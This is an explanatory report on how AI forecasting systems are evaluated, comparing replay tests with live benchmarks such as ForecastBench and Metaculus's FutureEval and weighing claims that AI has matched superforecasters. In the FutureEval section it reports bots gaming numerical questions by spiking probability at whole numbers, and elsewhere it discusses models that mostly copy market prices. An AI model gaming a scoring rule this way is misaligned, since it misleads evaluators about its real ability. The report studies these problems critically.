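
### When is replay good enough?

Replay is probably the best available way to compare versions of a system during development. Both versions face the same questions and mostly the same leaks, which cancels much of the error. But the error doesn't cancel if one version searches more and so finds more leaked pages. Wang and colleagues found that the models that read the most pages also gained the most from searching. In their well-protected replay, the gain seems to come from more thorough research, but a leaky replay could produce the same pattern.

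Developers can also tune a system to the test. Liptay and colleagues built a forecaster that scored 0.119, well ahead of any single agent, but they acknowledge it may be overfitted to their questions. FutureSearch treats live tournaments as the final test for this reason.

Replay can also rank models reasonably well if they have the same training cutoff and search the same frozen documents. Paleka and colleagues think that some flaws, such as questions that are trivially easy in hindsight, might not change the ranking, though models may differ in how well they exploit them. Rankings are less trustworthy when cutoffs differ. In the third Bench to the Future, the cutoffs range from June 2025 to May 2026, so a newer model may do better partly because its background knowledge is more recent.

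Absolute claims, such as that a system beats the best humans, need much stronger evidence, because even a small leak can raise a score by more than the gap between two good forecasters. Even a replay without leaks may cover too short a period. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics in 2025. A forecaster that assumed a particular candidate would win the election could do very well or very badly on dozens of questions, depending on who won. A thousand questions that depend on a few big events therefore provide far less evidence than a thousand independent ones. Testers can reduce this problem by replaying several periods, but Wang and colleagues' 287 questions all start from the same day.

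### Has anyone compared replay with live forecasting?

To find out how far replay can be trusted, researchers would have to test the same systems live and in replay on comparable questions, preferably the same ones. They could save the versions that made the live forecasts, rerun them in a replay once the outcomes were known, and see whether the scores and ranking changed. This would still not show whether a newer model had learned the outcomes in training, so the cutoff checks would remain necessary.

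Several groups have done something close to this. In *Bench to the Future*, Wildman and colleagues (2025) reported that replay gave results comparable to forecasts made with internet access on questions that were still open. FutureSearch, where they work, says the rankings matched too. Its forecaster, developed largely through replay, leads its replay leaderboard and came second of 284 in Metaculus's summer 2026 bot tournament. FutureSearch's best entry on ForecastBench is 19th of 506. Skill at replay therefore seems to carry over to live questions, although this is one company's system and the live questions were different from the replayed ones.

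Agentic Time Machine reports a strong correlation between replay scores and live scores on FutureX, a benchmark of unresolved questions. This supports using replay to rank systems, but it is little evidence that the absolute scores are accurate, because a replay that inflated every system's score by the same amount would leave the correlation unchanged.

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on 334 questions with news gathered afterwards using a date limit, and on 130 others with news gathered on the day each question opened. The models did not do significantly better on the first set. Lu suggests that the news service's short summaries may leak less than full pages. This seems plausible, since a summary would leave out sidebars. But the two sets of questions came from different months, and the comparison tests only for leaks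 through documents.

Liptay and colleagues came closest to using the same questions. Gemini 3 Pro had forecast their questions using research from the live web and scored 0.138. In the replay, the Claude Opus 4.6 agent scored 0.131 and the Gemini 3.1 Pro agent 0.143. They take the replay agents' accuracy as support for the method, but the live and replay forecasts used different models and different ways of doing research. They report no replay score for Gemini 3 Pro, which would have been the most direct comparison.

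## How do live benchmarks test AI models on future events?

Live benchmarks avoid the leaks that affect replays because nobody knows the answers when the AI systems submit their forecasts. Two established examples are the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval. As in an epidemic hub, many entrants answer the same questions by the same deadline, but the questions cover far more than one disease. The organisers also want to compare AI with skilled people, who are expensive and answer slowly. The ForecastBench team surveyed its human experts once, in 2024, and uses statistics to compare them with newer AI systems. Metaculus pays professionals to forecast alongside the bots.

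### A ForecastBench round

Every night, ForecastBench's software collects questions from nine sources. Four of them are platforms where people bet on or forecast events: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. ForecastBench calls the questions from these platforms "market" questions. One in September 2025 was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

The other five sources are datasets, including ACLED, which records political violence and protests around the world, and FRED, a collection of economic statistics. The software writes questions from these datasets by filling in a template. One such question from the same round was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre medley swimming record a month later.

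According to Karger and colleagues, the software gives priority to heavily traded market questions, which tend to be better written. A language model then sorts questions by topic and discards poor ones. Finally, the software draws equally from the sources and selects questions across a range of topics, so a developer gains little by tuning a system to one kind of question.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, set out the timetable. The software picks 500 questions, half from markets and half from datasets, ten days before forecasts are due. The gap leaves time to survey people when the organisers want human forecasts. AI teams see the questions only at midnight UTC on the due date and must upload their answers before the next midnight. The organisers publish the forecasts a day later, and the cycle repeats every two weeks. (The original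 rounds had 1,000 questions, half of them about pairs of events, such as a stock-market record and a recession.)

The 24-hour window is short by the standards of epidemic forecasting. Covid19 Forecast Hub Europe accepted files from Thursday to Monday, according to its *Preparing to submit*. Karger and colleagues chose a short window to make the benchmark harder to game, and they wanted enough questions that nobody could answer them all by hand.

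Each market question needs one probability. A dataset question can need up to eight, for dates from a week to ten years ahead, so a complete submission could contain as many as 2,250 probabilities. All the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a system that predicts a slight rise in inflation and one that predicts inflation will triple might both give a 95% chance of an increase and get the same score. An epidemic hub would distinguish them because it collects quantiles. ForecastBench's organisers planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026.

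### Adjusting for difficulty

ForecastBench starts from the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A plain average of these scores worked while everyone answered the same questions, but a system that joined in 2026 shares no questions with one that left in 2024.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score to solve this. The software estimates each question's difficulty, subtracts it from the forecaster's Brier score on that question, and averages the results. For a forecaster $i$ who gave probability $f_{ij}$ to question $j$, with outcome $o_j$ and estimated difficulty $\gamma_j$, the score over $n_i$ questions is

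$$D_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j\left[(f_{ij}-o_j)^2-\gamma_j\right]$$

Lower is still better, and a score can be negative.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced the calculation through the benchmark's public code. On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market's price on the due date. If the price implied a 60% chance and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.16. A forecaster who said 70% has a Brier score of 0.09 and an adjusted score of −0.07. Anyone who submitted the market's price on that day would get an adjusted score of zero.

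Dataset questions have no market price, so the software estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them. It uses a two-way fixed-effects model, which treats each Brier score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and some noise:

$$(f_{ij}-o_j)^2 = \alpha_i+\gamma_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

In the invented example below, only system A answered both questions.

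| System | Brier score, question 1 | Brier score, question 2 | Plain average | Adjusted score relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.08 | none | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| C | none | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

Judging by A's scores, question 2 was harder by 0.20. B did slightly better than A on the easy question, and C did much better than A on the hard one, so C ranks first although its plain average is the worst. The relative WIS in epidemic hubs is similar, but it uses ratios instead of the differences ForecastBench uses.

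B and C can be compared only through A. Real comparisons may need several such links, and each adds uncertainty. GPT-4.5, for example, came out in February 2025 and shares no questions with the superforecasters, who answered theirs in July 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge that the ranking becomes less reliable when forecasters have few questions in common. The software also stops using a model to estimate question difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff. An old model has little information about recent events, so its growing errors could make new questions look harder than they are.

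The institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Dominus reports that the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. The subtraction assumes that a harder question raises everyone's Brier score by the same amount, and Dominus checked this against real data. When the market's Brier score rose by 0.10, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.067, so a forecaster who happens to get many questions that the market found hard gains a small unearned advantage. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions moved their score by only 0.0006.

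### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

$$\text{Brier Index} = \left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)\times 100$$

A Brier score of 0.09 has a square root of 0.3, so its index is 70. A forecaster who gave 70% to everything that happened and 30% to everything that didn't would get the same index. Perfect forecasts score 100, and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

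The index is not the percentage of correct answers, though it looks like one. Someone who gave a 51% probability to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would have an index of only 51, despite being on the right side of 50% every time.

Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as proper, like the Brier score. A reader pointed out that for a single question the index depends on the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error and explained that it doesn't affect the ranking. The software averages Brier scores before taking the square root, so the forecaster with the lowest average still has the highest index.

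An adjusted score can be negative and would then have no square root. The software therefore adds back the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool. Dominus works through the superforecasters' result on the 57 of their market questions that had been resolved by August 2026:

1. Their plain Brier score was 0.0830, and the market's on the same questions was 0.1003.
2. The difference, 0.0830 − 0.1003, is −0.0173.
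3. The average difficulty of the whole pool was 0.0769, and adding it gives 0.0596.
4. The square root of 0.0596 is 0.244, and (1 − 0.244) × 100 is 75.6.

The pool's average difficulty changes as more questions resolve. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the questions in the pool had become harder on average. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, and their adjusted score was the same. Indexes from the same day can be compared, but a change between two dates may have nothing to do with the forecaster.

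### Three leaderboards

ForecastBench has three leaderboards, and a system can rank differently on each. The Baseline leaderboard is for language models without tools, special training or market prices, and is meant to measure progress in the models themselves. The Tournament leaderboard allows any method, including web search and combinations of models, and shows entrants the market price from the day the software picked the questions. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard.

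Models score much higher when they are given the market price. ForecastBench runs its own models on the same market questions with and without the price, and Dominus found a typical index of 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it. Some models do little more than copy the price. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions.

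Copying the market price doesn't quite match the market's score, because the price is ten days old when forecasts are due. On resolved questions, the older price had a worse Brier score (0.0843) than the price on the due date (0.0767). The organisers use the later price to set the difficulty because Tournament systems can search the web and may find it. This makes the market much harder to beat than an epidemic hub's baseline.

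New systems appear on the Tournament leaderboard only after 50 days, because early rankings depend too much on which questions resolve first. Even after 50 days, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there, according to Dominus's description of the institute's analysis.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a preliminary leaderboard that gives earlier results. A system joins it once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. The leaderboard excludes market questions, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* compares relying on it to marking an exam without the essays. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is fair because questions about one-off events probably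 need more judgement than questions about whether a number will rise.

The overall score on the Tournament leaderboard is the average of the market and dataset scores. The superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions therefore count as much as their 521 resolved dataset questions, so a few surprising events could noticeably change their overall score.

### Unresolved, missing and corrected answers

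The Mars question may not resolve until 2030. In the original design, Karger and colleagues scored such questions provisionally against the platform's crowd forecast from the day before, reasoning that the crowd tends to get closer to the truth as the date approaches. But a provisional score rewards agreement with the crowd, even when the crowd is wrong.

The organisers also filled in missing forecasts, using 50% for dataset questions and the crowd's forecast on the due date for market questions. The market rule was generous because it gave a system the crowd's accuracy on any question it skipped, but the organisers didn't want to give an advantage to teams that copied prices from the websites. By August 2026, according to Dominus, a system had to answer 95% of the questions to be ranked, and missing answers counted as 50%.

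According to Karger and colleagues, when a dataset changes, ForecastBench scores forecasts against the latest available figures and updates the results every night. Among the options open to an epidemic hub, this is most like scoring against the final figure, although ForecastBench never treats a figure as final.

A correction to the data changes the Brier score on a yes-or-no question only if it changes the answer, whereas the WIS used for hospital counts changes gradually. One question was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30 days of the preceding year (measured up to late September). Suppose the average was 10, ACLED first counted 9, and late reports then raised the count to 12. The answer would change from no to yes, and the Brier score of a forecaster who had said 20% would rise from 0.04 to 0.64. If the first count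 had been 4 and the corrected one 7, the score would not have changed.

Late reports could also bias the early answers towards no, because the question compares a recent month with older months whose records are more complete. Waiting a fixed time before scoring would reduce this problem, but ForecastBench would then take longer to rank new systems.

### FutureEval

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) has a leaderboard of AI models that all receive the same instructions. It also has a bot tournament every four months, with $50,000 in prizes, and a smaller contest every two weeks. Professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records on its site, answer some of the tournament questions.

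In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. A little over half of the questions had yes-or-no answers, and the rest were numerical or multiple-choice. One was about the average US petrol price in April. Metaculus released a question to the bots every two hours, day and night, and closed it after 90 minutes. The professionals had three days to answer each of their questions, and the bots answered those questions in the last 90 minutes of the three days.

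The professionals worked in private and could discuss the questions with one another, but the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus has also opened questions shared with one of its public contests to bots before revealing the community's forecast. ForecastBench gives its Tournament entrants a crowd's answer and tests whether they can improve on it, whereas Metaculus tries to make bots forecast without one. A bot with web search may still find a prediction market on the same event.

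### Peer scores

Metaculus doesn't need to estimate difficulty when it compares bots with professionals, because both answered the same questions. It uses a head-to-head score, which depends on how much probability each side gave to what happened:

$$\text{head-to-head score} = 100\times\ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right)$$

The bots' score against the professionals is 100 times the difference between their logarithmic scores. Suppose the bots give an event an 80% chance and the professionals give it 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8/0.7), or about +13. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.2/0.3), or about −41. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by an average of only 0.26 points, which means they gave the actual outcomes about a quarter of a percent more probability than the bots did.

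A peer score extends this to many entrants by averaging a forecaster's head-to-head scores against all the others. If three forecasters give probabilities of 80%, 70% and 50% to an event that happens, their peer scores are about +30, +10 and −40. The scores always add up to zero, and an average forecaster gets about zero whether the question was easy or hard. But a peer score depends on who else entered. A bot that scores +15 against hobbyists' bots might score −5 against professionals.

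Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of all ten professionals, using the median of each team's forecasts for yes-or-no questions. It chooses the bots by their results on questions that the professionals didn't answer. If it chose them by their results on the shared questions, it would partly be selecting for luck on those questions, and the comparison would overstate the bots' skill.

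Bots are ranked by the sum of their peer scores, so a missed question counts as zero, which hurts a good bot. FutureSearch's bot had one of the best averages in the spring but answered only 51 questions and finished 41st. A bad bot would gain by skipping questions on which it could expect a negative score. The worst-score rule at the German-Polish hub did not reward skipping in this way.

Some bot makers found a different way to raise their scores without forecasting better. On numerical questions, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, entrants had to spread their probability over a continuous range. Bots could submit forecasts with a sharp spike at every whole number and nothing in between, but people couldn't because they had to draw their curves on a screen. When Metaculus notices the problem, it now converts the question to a format that allows only whole numbers.

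FutureEval can also partly explain why one system does better than another, which epidemic hubs struggle to do. Metaculus enters dozens of its own bots with the same instructions and changes one part at a time. In the spring it ran eight language models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher one. If the setting made no difference, the chance of that would be about 0.4%, though the eight results are not fully independent because the bots answered the same questions. Among eleven bots with the same model but different search arrangements, none was clearly best.

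### Committing to a hidden forecast

Both benchmarks rely on the organisers to keep forecasts secret until the deadline and not to alter them. A commit-and-reveal system removes most of that reliance. A forecaster adds a long random string to a forecast and runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. The forecaster publishes only the code before the deadline. Afterwards they publish the forecast and the random string, and anyone can check that the two produce the same code.

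Without the random string, a rival could compute the code for each of the 101 whole-number percentages and see which one matched.

Commit-and-reveal prevents copying and later changes, but it creates a new way to cheat. Forecasters can refuse to reveal a forecast that turned out wrong, or commit to several forecasts under different names and reveal only the best. Organisers would need to give unrevealed forecasts a very bad score and limit each team to one identity. A public archive like an epidemic hub's is simpler and almost as good if the organisers are trustworthy. Commit-and-reveal is more useful when the organiser also competes or when a company has a financial stake in the result.

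### Comparison with an epidemic hub

Neither benchmark fixed its whole method before the first forecasts came in. ForecastBench introduced its difficulty adjustment about a year after it began, when many outcomes were already known, and the adjustment could have changed the ranking. The later switch to the Brier Index could not change the ranking produced by a given set of adjusted Brier scores. The code, questions and forecasts are public, so an outsider like Dominus can recalculate the results. Metaculus says its analysis generally follows the method it set out when the series began, except that in early 2025 it adopted a simpler way of choosing the bot team.

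| | Epidemic hubs | ForecastBench | FutureEval tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Mostly quantiles of weekly counts | Probabilities for yes-or-no questions | Probabilities for yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numerical questions |
| Schedule | Usually weekly | 500 questions every two weeks, with 24 hours to answer | A season every four months, with 90 minutes per question for bots |
| Baseline | A simple forecast of little change | The market price for market questions; 50% as an uninformed forecast | The other entrants, including Metaculus's own bots |
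| Human group | No separate group, though some teams use human judgement | Superforecasters and members of the public, surveyed in 2024 | Ten paid professionals in the same season |
| Missing entries | Rules vary; many evaluations set a minimum and use relative WIS | At least 95% required; gaps count as 50% | Count as zero in the ranking |
| Corrected data | Often the latest count when evaluators download the data | The latest available figures, updated nightly | Depends on each question's resolution criteria |
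| Public archive | Time-stamped forecasts and outcomes | Questions, forecasts, outcomes and code | Public questions and leaderboards; researchers can request more data |
| Preregistration | Forecasts recorded in advance; full evaluation plans are rare | Forecasts recorded in advance; scoring method changed later | Forecasts recorded in advance; general method published, then partly revised |

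## Have AI forecasters matched the best humans on live questions?

On both ForecastBench and FutureEval, the best AI systems now score about as well as the human experts. In mid-2025, Metaculus's professionals still beat the bots easily. It is less clear whether AI has caught up, because ForecastBench's human scores are more than two years old and both comparisons are too small to tell a tie from a modest human lead.

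### The July 2026 parity finding

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters on its Tournament leaderboard. Cassi AI had the best current system, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

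The human score comes from the median forecast of 39 superforecasters. For each system, the institute calculated a one-sided p-value, which is roughly the chance that a system as accurate as the superforecasters would score at least this far behind them. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so none of these systems was significantly worse than the superforecasters.

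A gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that bots and professionals are equal, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus's bots trailed its professionals by 8.9 points, which was not statistically significant. But they trailed by significant margins in the quarters before and after, by 11.3 and 17.7 points, so they probably hadn't caught up in between.

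The evidence that AI matches the best humans is stronger on dataset questions, such as whether an economic indicator will rise. According to the institute, AI systems matched the superforecasters on these questions in May. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions, and Torchcast had the top three. The institute thinks language models may have an advantage because these questions mostly require looking up data and checking how often similar events have happened.

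The institute gave more weight to the market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these too, as did one anonymous entry, and they were the first AI systems to do so. But Cassi's lead was only about 0.005. According to figures Dominus calculated in August, Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better on their own set of questions. Each of these two figures has a margin of error of about 0.017, more than three times Cassi's lead.

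The institute acknowledged most of this. It warned that results could shift as more questions resolve, that its statistical link to the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and that the overlapping margins of error were "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". It also promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by 5 December.

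### Are the 2024 forecasts still a fair comparison?

Eight days after the announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argued that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with people who had "left the track two years ago". Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasts, but it is right that the human forecasts in the comparison all date from July 2024, and no AI system in the July announcement answered the same questions as the humans.

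The age of the human forecasts could bias the comparison in either direction. Human judgement probably hasn't changed much in two years, but forecasters' tools have. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, so the same 39 people might do better today. The organisers of a new round will have to decide whether people who use AI still count as the human group. But ForecastBench scores market questions relative to the market's accuracy. If prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by the same margin is harder now, which would make the comparison unfair to the AI systems.

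Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little. It cites randomised research from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat individuals. A reader of the report by Bastani and colleagues had earlier made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single AI with the median of a human crowd, and that median usually beats any one member of the crowd. Both points seem right, because a median of 39 separate forecasts is harder to beat than a typical superforecaster but probably easier to beat than a team that can argue about the evidence. Cassi's system combines several models, so it also has some of the benefits of a crowd.

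Another complaint is that sports databases and climate records can answer some of the market questions. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment calls these dataset questions "in market clothing". If many market questions are like this, Cassi's lead on them is weaker evidence that it can judge unusual political events.

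Good Judgment points to a *Financial Times* comparison of an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions as a better test. Good Judgment says the AI was about as accurate as the market and relied heavily on market trackers, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. In September 2025, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market's estimate was in the low 90s, and the Federal Reserve cut rates. But the test was retrospective, and the Fed sets rates only about eight times a year, so there were few outcomes to score. A 100% forecast that comes true also gets a perfect score whether or not the certainty was justified.

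Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's statement that its professionals had led the AI systems in every quarterly contest "by a large margin". Metaculus's next two sets of results made that statement out of date.

### What a copied market price is worth

ForecastBench shows its entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. In August 2026, Dominus calculated how a system would score if it did no forecasting and simply returned that price. On the Brier Index, where always forecasting 50% earns 50, it would have scored 70.9 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than 70.9.

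Most of the benchmark's own models would have forecast better by copying the market price. Their typical index was 68.1 when they were shown this price, so their changes to it tended to make the forecast worse.

Dominus also compared the market price with 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. The test repeatedly drew random samples from each entry's questions to measure how much the entry's average depended on which questions it got. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

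The correction matters because some entries will beat the market by luck. Dominus first set aside 437 entries that were clearly worse than the market even without the correction. If the other 90 were exactly as good as the market, about two would still appear to beat it by chance. Two entries did appear to beat it, Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be tested without the correction, since other people had singled them out before the analysis. On that test, both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. The argument works for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled out Cassi's system for doing well on the same leaderboard, partly on the same questions, and a lucky entry would have been singled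 out too.

The headline result compares the 442 entries with the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the price they were shown. Dominus describes the entries as worse than the price they were shown, which makes the test sound easier than it was. Against that older price, fewer entries would probably have lost, and the leads of Cassi and the superforecasters would have been larger.

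The analysis is a forum post by one author, but it has public code, and its p-values and caveats match those in the institute's July post. It also reproduces the superforecasters' published index. The institute itself had reported that its top-performing models all had access to the market price, so the two sides disagree more about which number to publish than about the facts.

Good Judgment suspects that the leading AI systems may just be aggregating market prices. Copying alone can't explain Cassi's score, because even a system that found and submitted the newer price would have had an index of only 72.3. For some other highly ranked entries, as many as 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. This could be a sign of copying, but some matches may also arise independently, because about half of all market questions have a price below 5% or above 95%, and two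 forecasters who both consider an outcome nearly certain will often give almost the same number. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a Vaticinus Research preprint covering 25 ForecastBench rounds, reached a similar conclusion about AI models in general. It found that the models added almost no information to the market price and that larger models added no more than smaller ones, whereas the superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models. That finding also depends on the single human round from 2024, and the preprint came out before the July announcement.

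### A human score that moves by itself

The superforecasters' published index changes with the pool of questions, so comparing scores from different months can mislead readers about who is ahead. The table combines Dominus's figures with Good Judgment's published April scores.

| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of the pool (market's Brier score) | 0.056 | 0.077 |
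| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best named AI system's index | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Index for submitting the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

Cassi was one point ahead of the superforecasters when both were scored on the same day's scale. Comparing the superforecasters' April score with Cassi's August score would make the superforecasters appear almost four points ahead.

The AI systems improved even after accounting for the drift. In April, the best one scored slightly below the market price, and by August, Cassi scored more than four points above it. The question pool had become harder, so the rise from 75.8 to 76.6 greatly understates the improvement.

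### People and bots in the same season

FutureEval avoids the problem of old human scores by paying ten professionals to forecast alongside the bots. The table shows the scores of the team of ten bots against these professionals. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The scores up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the summer score comes from Wilson.

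| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1, estimated from the p-value |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 the difference was about 1%. The bots' improvement between those two seasons is much too large to be noise, but the further change in the summer could easily be noise (p = 0.784).

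The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. Despite the high p-value, this is probably weaker evidence of a tie than the spring result. The summer scores varied more from question to question, so the confidence interval is wider, and a human lead of six points would still be compatible with the data.

To show that the teams are practically equal, Metaculus would have to choose beforehand the largest gap it would ignore, then check that the whole interval fell within that margin. With a five-point margin, the spring result would just pass and the summer result would fail. Metaculus does not appear to have set a margin, and it warns that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie".

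In the spring, Metaculus picked the ten bots by their total score on the 227 questions it had not given to the professionals, so the choice did not use the questions in the comparison. The bots may still have had a small advantage, because Metaculus picked them for their results that same season, and some of the questions used to pick them may have depended on the same events as those in the comparison. It picked the professionals for their records in earlier contests.

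In the spring, nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot. In the summer only four did, though people still held six of the top ten places. The spring professionals beat the bot team on 64% of the questions, but the bot team's wins tended to be larger. The bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on the other two types, although Metaculus cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this because the samples are small.

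The teams were close even though the individual professionals were clearly better. Combining the bots helped, since the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals' team in the spring, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The professionals may have gained less from combining their forecasts because they could read one another's beforehand, which would tend to make the forecasts more alike.

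Adding more bots to a team eventually lowered its score. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In most epidemic hubs, a plain median of all the eligible models does well, but those hubs have far fewer entrants, most of them research groups. An AI hub with open entry would probably need a qualifying round.

The systems that have caught up also consist of more than a language model. The best of Metaculus's own bots, which all follow the same simple instructions, came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026, behind bots with more elaborate research methods and often newer models. In November, Alexander (2026) estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialised systems.

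### The 2026 Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a public contest in which people and bots forecast the same questions. In the spring 2026 season, two people finished first and second and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* and de Neufville, who works with Preseen.

The bots were doing better in the summer. On 20 August, before the season ended, they held five of the top ten places, and a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, ahead of the leading person's 621. The autumn Cup has no final result yet because it ends on 1 January 2027, according to its Metaculus page.

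A Cup season has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who finishes first. Bots can also research every question thoroughly all season, which few volunteers have time to do. Despite the connection with Preseen, de Neufville compares the results to exhibition matches. The results show that bots can compete with strong amateurs and professionals in public, but FutureEval's comparison of fixed teams is better evidence about whether bots or humans are more accurate.

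Alexander goes further, writing that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The evidence so far from ForecastBench and FutureEval fits "equal" reasonably well but gives little support for "beat".

Even if AI systems equaled the best humans in these contests, the result would apply mainly to the kind of question the contests ask, which usually concerns a single event and resolves within months. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a market crash if a particular party wins an election. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to in November thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

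### What a fairer test would need

Epoch AI, a research group that republishes ForecastBench's scores, describes the benchmark as having no risk of contamination. That is true of the outcomes, but a system can get most of its score on market questions from the market price in its instructions. The price was public before the deadline, so it isn't leakage, though it does make the absolute score a poor measure of what the system contributed. Dominus recommends marking on the leaderboard the score a system would get by copying the market price. This would take the organisers almost no work, because their software already calculates nearly everything needed.

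A current human group is much more expensive. The institute's new round will help, but Good Judgment points out that if it is another one-off survey, its results will start going out of date immediately. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on questions that decision-makers choose, with everyone's forecasts on a public dashboard.

Such a contest would also need many more questions. In the spring, 99 shared questions gave FutureEval a margin of error of about 3.6 points. With the same variation between questions, narrowing that to one point would take about 1,300 questions, or thirteen such seasons. Bots could answer that many in a few days, but ten professionals who get three days for each question would take so long that different systems would have replaced the bots before the professionals finished.

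## Can abilities other than forecasting be tested prospectively?

Later events settle forecasting questions, so nobody has to write the answers or keep them secret. In a test of mathematics, programming or research, someone has to write new problems and usually works out the answers too. The test can still be prospective if no participant knows the answers, but someone has to keep them secret, and good new problems are scarce.

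CASP, a contest held every two years, has tested predictions of protein structure prospectively since 1994. Laboratories measure protein structures for their own research, and CASP's organisers ask them for a protein's amino acid sequence before they publish its structure. Teams predict the structure from the sequence, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory's measurements. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how much of the protein the team placed close to its measured position. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which could not have looked up the unpublished structures, had a median score of about 92, far ahead of every other team.

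CASP's organisers don't have to invent test problems, because laboratories would measure the protein structures anyway, and those measurements are mostly enough to judge which predictions were right. Other fields rarely have both advantages.

### Contests and dated coding tasks

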